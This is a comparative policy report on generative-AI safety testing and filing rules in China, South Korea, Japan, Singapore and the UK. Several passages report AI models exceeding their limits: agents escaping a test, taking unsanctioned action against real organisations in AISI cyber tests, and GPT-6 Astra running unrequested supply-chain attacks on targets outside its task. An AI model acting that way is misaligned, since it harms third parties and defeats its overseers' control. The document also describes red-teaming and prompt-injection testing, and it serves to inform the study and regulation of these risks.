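Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services on 10 July 2023. The Measures, as published in Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images and other content. They set no compute threshold, so they can cover a small company's image app but do not cover a much larger model that never leaves the laboratory.

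The assessment and filing duties apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the population, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026). Regulators seem to interpret this condition broadly, since the filed services include the AI features on Apple's and Samsung's phones.

The Measures exempt research, development and internal use as long as the company does not offer the service to the public in mainland China. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal guide to the filing rules, a company that runs a question-answering tool only for its own staff generally does not have to file, though data protection law still applies. Under the exemption, the Measures would also not apply to a test like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

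A company that offers its own model to the public needs a national filing, but one whose app simply calls a model that someone else has filed only has to register with the local internet regulator. Many companies assume they need neither if the model's maker has already filed. Mondaq describes one that added a filed model to its product through an API. Local inspectors told it to complete the procedure for its own app.

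The line between the two is unclear when a company modifies a filed model. Writing prompts or connecting the model to a company's documents normally doesn't change its status. Substantial further training can create a new model that needs its own filing, but no public rule specifies how much training that takes. Mondaq suggests looking at whether the weights have changed, whether the model's abilities have changed materially, and who controls it.

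### The 31 risks

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), issued by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, sets out much of what the assessment must contain. It tells providers to assess themselves against its requirements when they file and to submit the report.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps nearly all of the numbers. Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard. CSET, which translated it, doubts how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry. But the standard exists to support filing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get its service filed.

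Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- **Violations of "socialist core values" (eight risks).** These include incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, and "false and harmful information".
- **Discrimination (nine).** The grounds include ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age and health.
- **Commercial violations (five).** Examples are infringing intellectual property and disclosing trade secrets.
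- **Violations of other people's rights (seven).** These cover harm to physical or mental health, defamation, and misuse of someone's likeness or personal information.
- **Inaccurate or unreliable answers (two).** These matter mainly for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, counselling and finance.

### Samples and pass marks

The assessment begins with the training data. Before a company collects data from a source, such as a website, it must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it must not use the source. The company must repeat the check after collection and filter all the data before training. Data from outside mainland China must be "reasonably combined" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

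The company also writes the materials for its own tests. It must have a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a company with a 2,000-question bank can choose which risks the other 870 cover.

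| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with keywords or classifiers | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, with keywords or classifiers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
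| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A large collection can meet these marks and still contain a lot of unacceptable material. At the 96% mark, a collection of one billion documents could include 40 million unacceptable ones.

The requirement in the last row stops companies from passing by making a model refuse or avoid every sensitive question. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", along with topics such as gender and health. Answers that breach the core values still count against the model in the content test.

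The 90% mark applies to the model's original output, before any other processing, so a company cannot use an output filter to raise the score. The model's refusal training still counts. The EU's code goes further by giving testers, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

The national standard is formally weaker than the 2024 document in one respect. It keeps the 90% mark and the 5% limit on data sources in its main text, but moves the marks for refusals and for sampled training data to an appendix labelled "for reference", so a company could argue that it may use another method.

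### What a score of 92% means

Suppose a company draws 1,000 questions at random from its bank and reviewers find one of the 31 risks in 80 of the answers. The pass rate is 92%, two percentage points above the 90% pass mark.

Another sample of questions would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the square root of 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.86 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 1.7 points either way, so the model's true pass rate on questions of this kind is probably between 90.3% and 93.7%. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the sample contains half of them, and the margin for the whole bank shrinks to about 1.2 points. Both ranges are above 90%, so the model probably deserves its pass.

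Luck matters more when a model's true pass rate is close to the 90% threshold. A model with a true pass rate of 89% has about a one-in-six chance of scoring 900 or more. The standard sets no limit on repeat attempts, and over three attempts with fresh samples, the chance of at least one pass rises to roughly four in ten. Requiring the lower end of the margin of error to exceed 90% would largely remove this problem.

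The margin of error accounts only for random sampling, not for whether the questions were hard enough or resemble what users ask. The state sets the pass mark, but each company writes its own questions, so two companies with the same score may have taken very different tests.

The score also counts every failure equally. The 80 bad answers could all be mild stereotypes about people from one province, or they could include recruitment material for terrorists. If a bank had 50 questions each on terrorism, separatism and ethnic hatred, a model that failed all 150 and no others would score 92.5% on average, higher than the model in the example.

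The refusal test would probably catch that model. The smallest refusal bank allowed has 500 questions, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks. A model that answered all 60 questions on those three subjects and refused the rest would refuse only 88% and fail. A model that answered only the 20 questions on one of those subjects would refuse 96% and would probably pass both tests.

Rare failures are even harder to find. If a model gives a seriously harmful answer to one in 10,000 such questions, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such answer. A service that received a million of these questions a day would produce about 100 such answers daily. Even a perfect score on 1,000 questions is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The rate in ordinary use should be lower because the questions target known risks, but this does not apply to people who are seeking harmful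 answers.

Users also rarely ask for prohibited content plainly. In *EADC*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a set of more than 4,435 questions and answers from Chinese and EU rules to test for less obvious violations. Some questions hide a forbidden subject behind slang or role-play, and others split an illegal task into harmless-looking steps. In some conversations, the user's identity changes partway through, which should trigger the rules that protect minors. The researchers report that most of five leading models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.5, failed to recognise such risks in a first trial. The trial used only three questions per category, so it is weak evidence about any one model. But it points to a gap in the Chinese standard, which does not expressly require companies to include disguised or multi-step requests in their question banks.

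### Who runs the tests and who sees the results

Under the 2024 document, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. The assessor marks each requirement "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and gives evidence. At least three people must sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the whole assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. One person can fill two of these roles.

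A company that fails a test can still file if it explains that another measure achieves the same effect or describes how it plans to meet the requirement later. The report then concludes that the company has met the requirements "partially". Neither document says whether the regulator must reject such a filing, so the regulator has a good deal of discretion even though the pass marks are precise.

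The national standard reads like an inspector's manual, with instructions to check records, enter test questions through the service's interface and interview staff, so officials or a hired firm could use it as easily as the provider. The provider has to assess the model again after an important update.

The public learns which services have completed the procedure but does not normally see their scores. An app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

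Some duties continue after release. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes TC260 guidance from September 2025 that sorts incidents at generative AI services into four levels of severity. A provider must immediately report the more serious ones, including grave violations of the core values and large data leaks, if they happen five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or could harm society. General cybersecurity rules give most network operators four hours to report a relatively serious incident.

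### Weapons, hacking and loss of control

TC260's 2024 document contains one passage on the dangers that Western frontier laws mainly address. It tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and focus on risks such as AI that writes malware or helps create biological or chemical weapons. The document sets no question bank or pass mark for these risks, and the national standard left the passage out.

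The tests could still include a request for a nerve agent recipe, since the 31 risks cover endangering national security and any other content the law forbids. But the tests measure only whether the model gives an unacceptable answer, so a model that could provide the recipe but refuses gets the same mark as one that lacks the ability.

The government has addressed these dangers mainly in general terms. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, names loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI, but it is guidance and sets no pass marks. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Mondaq reports that the article supports the technology and emphasizes ethics and the monitoring and assessment of risk. The article gives regulators a legal basis for going further, but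 does not itself create a test.

In August 2025, the industry ministry and other departments published a draft on ethics reviews that would cover research as well as products. Certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems and systems that steer public opinion, would need a second review by outside experts. The draft comes closer to addressing loss of control, and it would apply before there is any service to file. However, a committee would review the project and might never test the model.

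The most specific work on frontier risks is voluntary. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped draft the 2024 document, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" beyond which a developer should suspend development or release. The laboratory tested a range of models that year and found that none crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Those models are now more than a year old. No law requires DeepSeek or Alibaba to run the same tests, and crossing a red line would not affect a filing.

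### Filing in practice

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and local regulators had registered 955 apps or functions, according to ABC Color. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435 (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026)). One company can file several services, so these are not counts of models or companies.

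The number of filings suggests that the procedure is fairly routine. Beijing's city government says individual guidance for applicants has cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). By February the city had completed 216 filings, more than anywhere else in the country.

Some companies probably wait much longer. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI functions on Apple's phones, completed its filing on 8 July 2026 (IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026)). Its filing number contains the date 16 June 2025. If that is when the application entered the system, Apple waited more than a year. The same July notice listed six other phone services, including those of Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung (天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*). Companies cannot monitor services that run on the phone itself while the phone is offline,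 so the national standard requires a module on the device that reviews output, keeps safety logs and updates its keyword library when the phone reconnects.

Regulators act against companies that skip the procedure. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, began a campaign against abuses of AI apps and made missing filings and registrations a priority of its first phase. By July it had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, Mondaq reports. This total covers all kinds of violations, so it is unclear how many of the products lacked a filing. But it is more than ten times the number of services on the national list, which suggests that many small products reach users without anyone assessing them.

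### Open-weight models

Many of China's best-known models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The Interim Measures regulate services, so publishing the weights does not by itself appear to require a filing. A filing is required when someone uses the model to serve the Chinese public. According to Mondaq, a company that puts an unfiled open model on its own servers and offers it under its own name will usually need a national filing, even though it did not train the model.

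This makes the company that deals with users responsible for the assessment, which makes sense for unlawful content because that company controls the service. It works less well for dangerous capabilities. If an open model could help someone make a weapon, the harm might come from a person who downloads it and never offers a service, so the filing requirement would not apply to them.

China is also starting to control releases abroad through export law. On 23 October 2026 Chinese state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them overseas (Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*). MiniMax said that it had registered with the Ministry of Commerce and that the registration covered the export of technology. A week earlier the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related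 to models and agents, while promising simpler licensing for open-source technology. The controls are meant to keep strategically important technology in China, and there is no sign that registration involves a safety test. The state would still gain an opportunity to stop an open release, which the Interim Measures do not clearly provide.

### Human-like services and the rules of 2026

China has also begun regulating companion chatbots. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of the companion app Zhumengdao after its virtual characters produced vulgar content. National interim measures on human-like interaction services were issued in 2026 and took effect that July, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm overview by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), describes them as the latest addition to a system that began with rules on recommendation algorithms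 in 2022. One human-like service completed the national filing in September or October.

The question bank has another limit for these services. A reviewer can tell from one answer whether it is obscene, but a user may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot over months of conversations in which every answer is acceptable. The national standard lists harm to mental health among its 31 risks but requires only 20 questions on it. A useful test would have to follow users, or at least simulate long conversations, instead of calculating a pass rate for individual answers.

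The regulator has also consulted on rules for "digital humans" (virtual people in online content) and announced voluntary guidance on emotional dependence and other ethical risks, according to 黃's *《駐京專電》網信辦：就《數字虛擬人信息服務管理辦法》公開徵求意見*. China still has no general AI statute. In July 2026 its main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, called for faster work on one.

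## South Korea, Japan and Singapore: one statutory duty, one purchasing rule, one toolkit

South Korea has a general AI statute, which China still lacks. Since 22 January 2026, the statute has required the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Japan's 2025 AI law imposes no testing duty, but the Japanese government requires checks on the generative AI it buys. Singapore publishes voluntary test methods.

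Judging by the estimates in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), no developer based in South Korea, Japan or Singapore has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The three countries therefore have to govern models built mostly by foreign companies, which they "cannot license or tax".

### Which models South Korea's law covers

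The AI Basic Act applies to companies that develop or provide AI, including some outside Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). It has separate duties for generative AI, "high-impact" AI and "high-performance" AI, the last of which is roughly the Korean counterpart of the EU's systemic-risk class. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the Act gives little detail on which companies owe which duty. The Ministry of Science and ICT added detail in a decree that took effect on the same day as the Act.

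Under the decree, a model belongs to the high-performance class only if its training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP, it is state of the art, and its potential harm is severe enough. A model above the compute threshold is therefore exempt if it fails either of the other tests, and it could presumably drop out of the class once newer models overtake it. In the EU, by contrast, a company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP has to argue that the model doesn't belong in the EU's equivalent class.

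When the law took effect, the ministry believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). If Epoch AI's estimates are right, compute alone cannot explain this, because the three models it puts above the threshold had already been released. The ministry may have used lower estimates or decided that these models failed another condition. Companies have released stronger models since then, but there is no sign that the ministry has named any of them as covered.

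The government also said that no domestic service yet counted as high-impact AI, which it takes to mean fully automated systems in critical sectors such as energy, transport and finance. Highly automated cars might qualify later. So at first, only the transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes, clearly applied to any Korean company.

The EU and California already had rules in force for the most powerful models, so officials' description of the safety duty for frontier AI as a world first is debatable.

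### What a covered developer would owe

Article 32 of the Act requires the developer of a covered model to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, including after release. The developer must also monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the ministry, as the blog MARKKOREA (2026) outlines.

The company would have wide freedom to choose which risks to look for. Schwab and colleagues found that the Act does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or any other catastrophic danger by name. It covers broader areas, including critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, requires companies to look for four specific risks in every model.

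Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU obliges developers to evaluate their models, but the body of their paper counts Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding evaluation duty that applies to model developers. In practice, a company can hardly assess the risks of a frontier model without testing it. But Article 32, at least in MARKKOREA's outline, does not specify a test, an elicitation standard or an outside evaluator.

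The Act also provides a legal basis for an AI Safety Institute, which will oversee assessments of safety and trust but has no enforcement powers. The ministry enforces the Act. It can order a company to stop or correct a breach, and can fine the company only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), roughly one-fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. According to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, the decree requires companies fined for ignoring such orders to appoint a domestic agent, which should make foreign companies easier to reach.

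*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the obligations but promised flexible enforcement. The ministry will not investigate or penalise companies for at least a year, so sanctions cannot begin before 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend this grace period. A support desk helps companies work out whether the law covers them. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the ministry depends largely on companies coming forward.

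Neither the Act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents to the government. In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a notice for high-performance AI that might partly fill this gap. In voluntary guidelines, Korea's financial regulator asks financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident might grow into a risk to the financial system, even before any harm has occurred.

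Kim and Omaar (2025) argue in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a critique published by the think tank ITIF, that compute thresholds and reporting duties like Korea's are more likely to add paperwork than to make companies accountable. The criticism is fair, since Korea's duty may not cover any model and nobody enforces it yet. The reports could still be valuable once a model qualifies, because Korea is one of the few places that require anyone to share risk-assessment results with a named authority. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined include such a requirement.

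### Japan: checks as a condition of sale

According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), Japan's AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for companies. A developer can release an untested model to the Japanese public without breaking the Act.

The testing requirements are in a 2026 guideline on how the government buys and uses generative AI. Suppliers must meet them through check sheets that are part of procurement. The guideline requires verification before release and again after a major update to the model.

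If a ministry wanted a system to summarise letters from the public, the supplier would go through the check sheet, and the system would have to pass verification before officials could use it. If the supplier later replaced the underlying language model with a new version, the system would need verification again, even if its screens and functions looked the same. Repeating the verification is sensible because a new model may invent details or follow malicious instructions where the old one did not. A supplier that builds on another company's model would also need to know when that model changes, and would therefore have a reason to ask the developer for notice.

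The guideline also requires public bodies and the companies that supply them to report AI incidents. It binds only companies that sell to the government, wherever their models were built, and they can sell the same product to everyone else without these checks. Japan uses its purchasing rule to obtain evidence of safety, rather than to favour domestic suppliers. In South Korea, by contrast, amendments due to take effect in July 2026 create a system for identifying AI products that public buyers should consider first, as part of a package to promote the industry, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

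Japanese guidance may have more force than its legal status suggests. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The expert cited government guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds, which named no company, though everyone understood which supplier it meant. Schwab and colleagues conclude that such documents produce "administrative and commercial compulsion" instead of legal force. This is plausible for a Japanese firm that deals with the same ministry every year, but the conclusion rests largely on an interview, and an American developer with few government contracts in Japan may feel much less pressure.

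### Singapore: methods anyone can use

Singapore's two main tools are the AI Verify Testing Framework and the 2026 Starter Kit for testing applications built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The Starter Kit is for testing finished applications, not the models inside them. Neither tool is binding. Together with Singapore's guidelines on securing AI systems and its governance framework for generative AI, they cover safety testing, red teaming, resistance to attack and data integrity. AI Verify is one of the few government toolkits that name specific technical attacks, and it also addresses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

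To see what testing an application involves, take a bank that buys access to a language model and builds an assistant that answers customers' questions from the bank's own documents. Tests on these subjects might run as follows:

- **Safety.** Testers ask the assistant a prepared set of questions, including some it should refuse, and count the harmful answers.
- **Red teaming.** People try to talk the assistant into misbehaving, for example by posing as a member of staff.
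- **Adversarial robustness.** Testers reword or misspell the same request to see whether a safeguard that worked on the original still holds.
- **Prompt injection.** Testers hide an instruction in a document that the assistant will read, such as an order to reveal another customer's balance, and check whether it obeys.
- **Data pipeline integrity.** Testers check whether an outsider could slip a false document into the library from which the assistant takes its answers.

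If the assistant obeyed the hidden instruction in 14 of 200 documents, the failure rate would be 7%. The bank cannot retrain the model, but it can strip hidden text from documents or stop the assistant from seeing other customers' accounts, and then repeat the test. If the rate fell to 1%, the company would usually have to decide whether that was low enough, because Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of evaluation provisions name a kind of test without setting a threshold.

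Testing applications makes sense for a country with many companies that use AI and no frontier developer. The bank can fix the parts of its application that it controls. The tests also find faults that a developer's own evaluation would miss, because the developer has never seen the bank's documents. But passing them is little evidence of whether someone could use the underlying model to plan a cyberattack.

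Companies have several reasons to use these tools voluntarily. The simplest is that using a published method is cheaper than designing one. A company can also show the results to customers who want evidence that a product is safe, and voluntary testing may gradually become standard in the market. Singapore's governance framework proposes a baseline of required safety tests and, eventually, a system of accreditation, so companies that start testing now would have less to change later. These motives are plausible, but Schwab and colleagues recorded the provisions of documents and did not measure how many companies comply.

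The only firm commitment in Singapore's approach to evaluation appears to be the government's promise, in its 2023 national AI strategy, to test frontier models itself.

### What the study of twenty jurisdictions found

Schwab and colleagues defined a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but matters as a market or a regional rule-maker. Their sample includes France, Britain, the EU, Kenya, Brazil and Taiwan. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that address general-purpose AI. They accepted only original texts, and recorded each provision on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions or incident reporting, along with its legal force. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

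The result was 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of them, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Testing is even less likely to be compulsory:

| Provisions on evaluation and verification | Number |
|---|---|
| All provisions | 136 |
| Allow or require self-assessment | 90 |
| Allow or require an independent third party | 30 |
| In binding law | 6 |
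| In binding law and impose a test or check on someone | 4 |

The middle rows overlap because some documents offer a choice.

These figures show that most rules lack legal force, but not that administrative or commercial pressure takes its place. The study found such pressure in particular cases, including Japan's guidance and the central bank's AI guidance in the United Arab Emirates, where a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. More than half of the study's 181 recommendations rest only on the authority of the body that published them. Only 32 come from a body that has enforcement powers and expects companies to comply or explain why not.

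The study is a working paper with an unrepresentative sample, and it excludes defence and national security, where some of the strictest rules may be. The researchers used an AI model to help extract most of the records. They also used AI-assisted translation for the Korean texts, though they checked the translations and had experts review them. The counts measure how much governments have written, so a long document of mild advice adds more than a short statute.

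### Whether soft rules are enough

One argument for soft rules is that governments can write and change them quickly. South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect 13 months later, and the first fines cannot come until 2027. A ministry can revise a check sheet as soon as testers discover a new attack. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that guidance can also be more detailed than a statute. It can change behaviour too. Another expert in the Schwab study says that industry in Chile at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

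However, binding law can also leave the details to documents that are easy to change, which weakens the argument about speed. Korea put its compute threshold in a decree, so the government can revise it without a new statute. The EU similarly left testing methods to a code.

The main objection to soft rules is that nobody can compel a developer to act on a bad result. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can order changes. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, can publish its findings but has no legal power over the developer. A government buyer has slightly more leverage. If a Japanese ministry found that a supplier's system leaked personal data, it could refuse to buy the system until the supplier fixed it. For a supplier that depends on government contracts, the risk of losing a sale is probably a stronger incentive than a $20,300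 fine.

A purchasing rule works best when the buyer is the one at risk. If a ministry discovered that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, refusing to buy it would protect nobody, because the novice could get the model elsewhere. If the governments of several large economies asked for the same evidence before buying, developers would have a stronger commercial reason to test, though a developer could still decide that the lost sales would cost less than delaying a release.

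Of the three, only Korea's law could in principle apply to such a model, but it allows orders only for breaches. A developer that had assessed the danger, taken some steps to reduce it and reported the result could argue that it had complied, and the ministry would have to show that those steps were inadequate. The ministry has not yet applied the duty to any model.

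## The United Kingdom: a state tester without legal power

Britain has no law on frontier AI, but it has one of the most experienced government testers of frontier models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has roughly 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). MLex (2025) reports that by December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models and bypassed the safeguards of every one. AISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model, report an incident or change a release.

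### How AISI gets models and tests them

Developers give AISI access by agreement, often before release. The institute has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI have also given it deep access to their systems so it can attack their safeguards and help strengthen them.

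The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't need anyone's permission to test an open-weight model. In a 2025 ministerial letter, *Letter AI Security Institute*, the government told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In 2026 the institute found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap gives governments an estimate of how long they have before anyone can download hacking abilities that only a few companies now control.

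The letter limits the institute to the most serious risks and leaves bias to others. AISI tests whether models can help with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and looks for signs that they might escape human control. It also studies how persuasive models are.

AISI's cyber tests use "deliberately permissive conditions", according to its *Incident Report*, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In one test that OpenAI has described, agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden "flag". The prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. AISI gave them live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. To measure the model's underlying ability, it also switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests. This is close to the elicitation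 that the EU's code demands, but it carries risk, and in some of these tests agents took unsanctioned action against real organisations.

AISI publishes many of its results, methods and tools, but it also works with the national security agencies, so some findings probably stay inside government. No law sets a deadline for publication or entitles the public to a report on any particular model.

### What the 2026 tests found

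In April AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

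The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts in May, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, there would be about an 18% chance of a result at least this favourable to the newer version even if the two versions were equally able (Fisher's exact test). The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress.

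AISI tested GPT-6 Astra more for its conduct than its skill. It ran a pre-release version in simulations with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the task's scope. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

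OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite in Astra's system card, which described the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be right, because a hacking exercise is much more likely than ordinary coding work to lead a model to attack someone. Customers also get the model with its classifiers on, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of what they will see. But it shows that a developer's own tests can miss behaviour that an outsider's tests bring out.

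### Whether a result has changed a release

No published AISI result is known to have stopped or delayed a release. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its finding on 28 September. OpenAI's system card shows that it knew of similar behaviour by launch, as it describes independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. The launch announcement left this out, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in publicising them.

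Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, but it announced the model before AISI published its results, and there is no sign that the institute influenced the decision. Brundage and colleagues noted that developers made safety fixes before launch, which is AISI's clearest known effect. A private warning could also have changed a release without outsiders knowing.

### When developers refuse

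Developers have withheld models from AISI almost since it began. In 2024, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs reported that the institute had been unable to get some models for testing before release, despite the agreement at the November 2023 AI summit.

The most recent known case is Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic gave American testers, but not AISI, access before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the institute did not get to test before release. Anthropic did not explain why, and British officials feared a wider "protectionist shift" among American companies.

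The decision may not have been Anthropic's alone. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The block cannot have been complete, since at about the same time AISI tested Astra before its release. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that testing had resumed and included Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

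### The bill that has not appeared

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). More than two years after taking office, the Labour government has not published a bill to do this. Asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, a government minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, 2026).

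After the incidents of summer 2026, Narayan told Reuters in August that the government would consider regulation to require testing before release if it proved necessary (ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*). On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its inquiry, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, covered harm to people's rights from the development and use of AI, a much wider subject than tests of frontier models.

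In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*.

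A week later the government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. Accounts of its reach differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere, test their products, make them test their own models and punish those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller works for a company that monitors such agents, and he wants the bill to go further. He reports that when an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

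Miller's reading is closer to the government's stated purpose, which is to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Ministers will settle much of the detail later, in secondary legislation. Even on Smith's reading, the bill would cover a developer because an energy company or data centre relied on its model, and that probably would not give AISI a general right to see new models before release. Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*.

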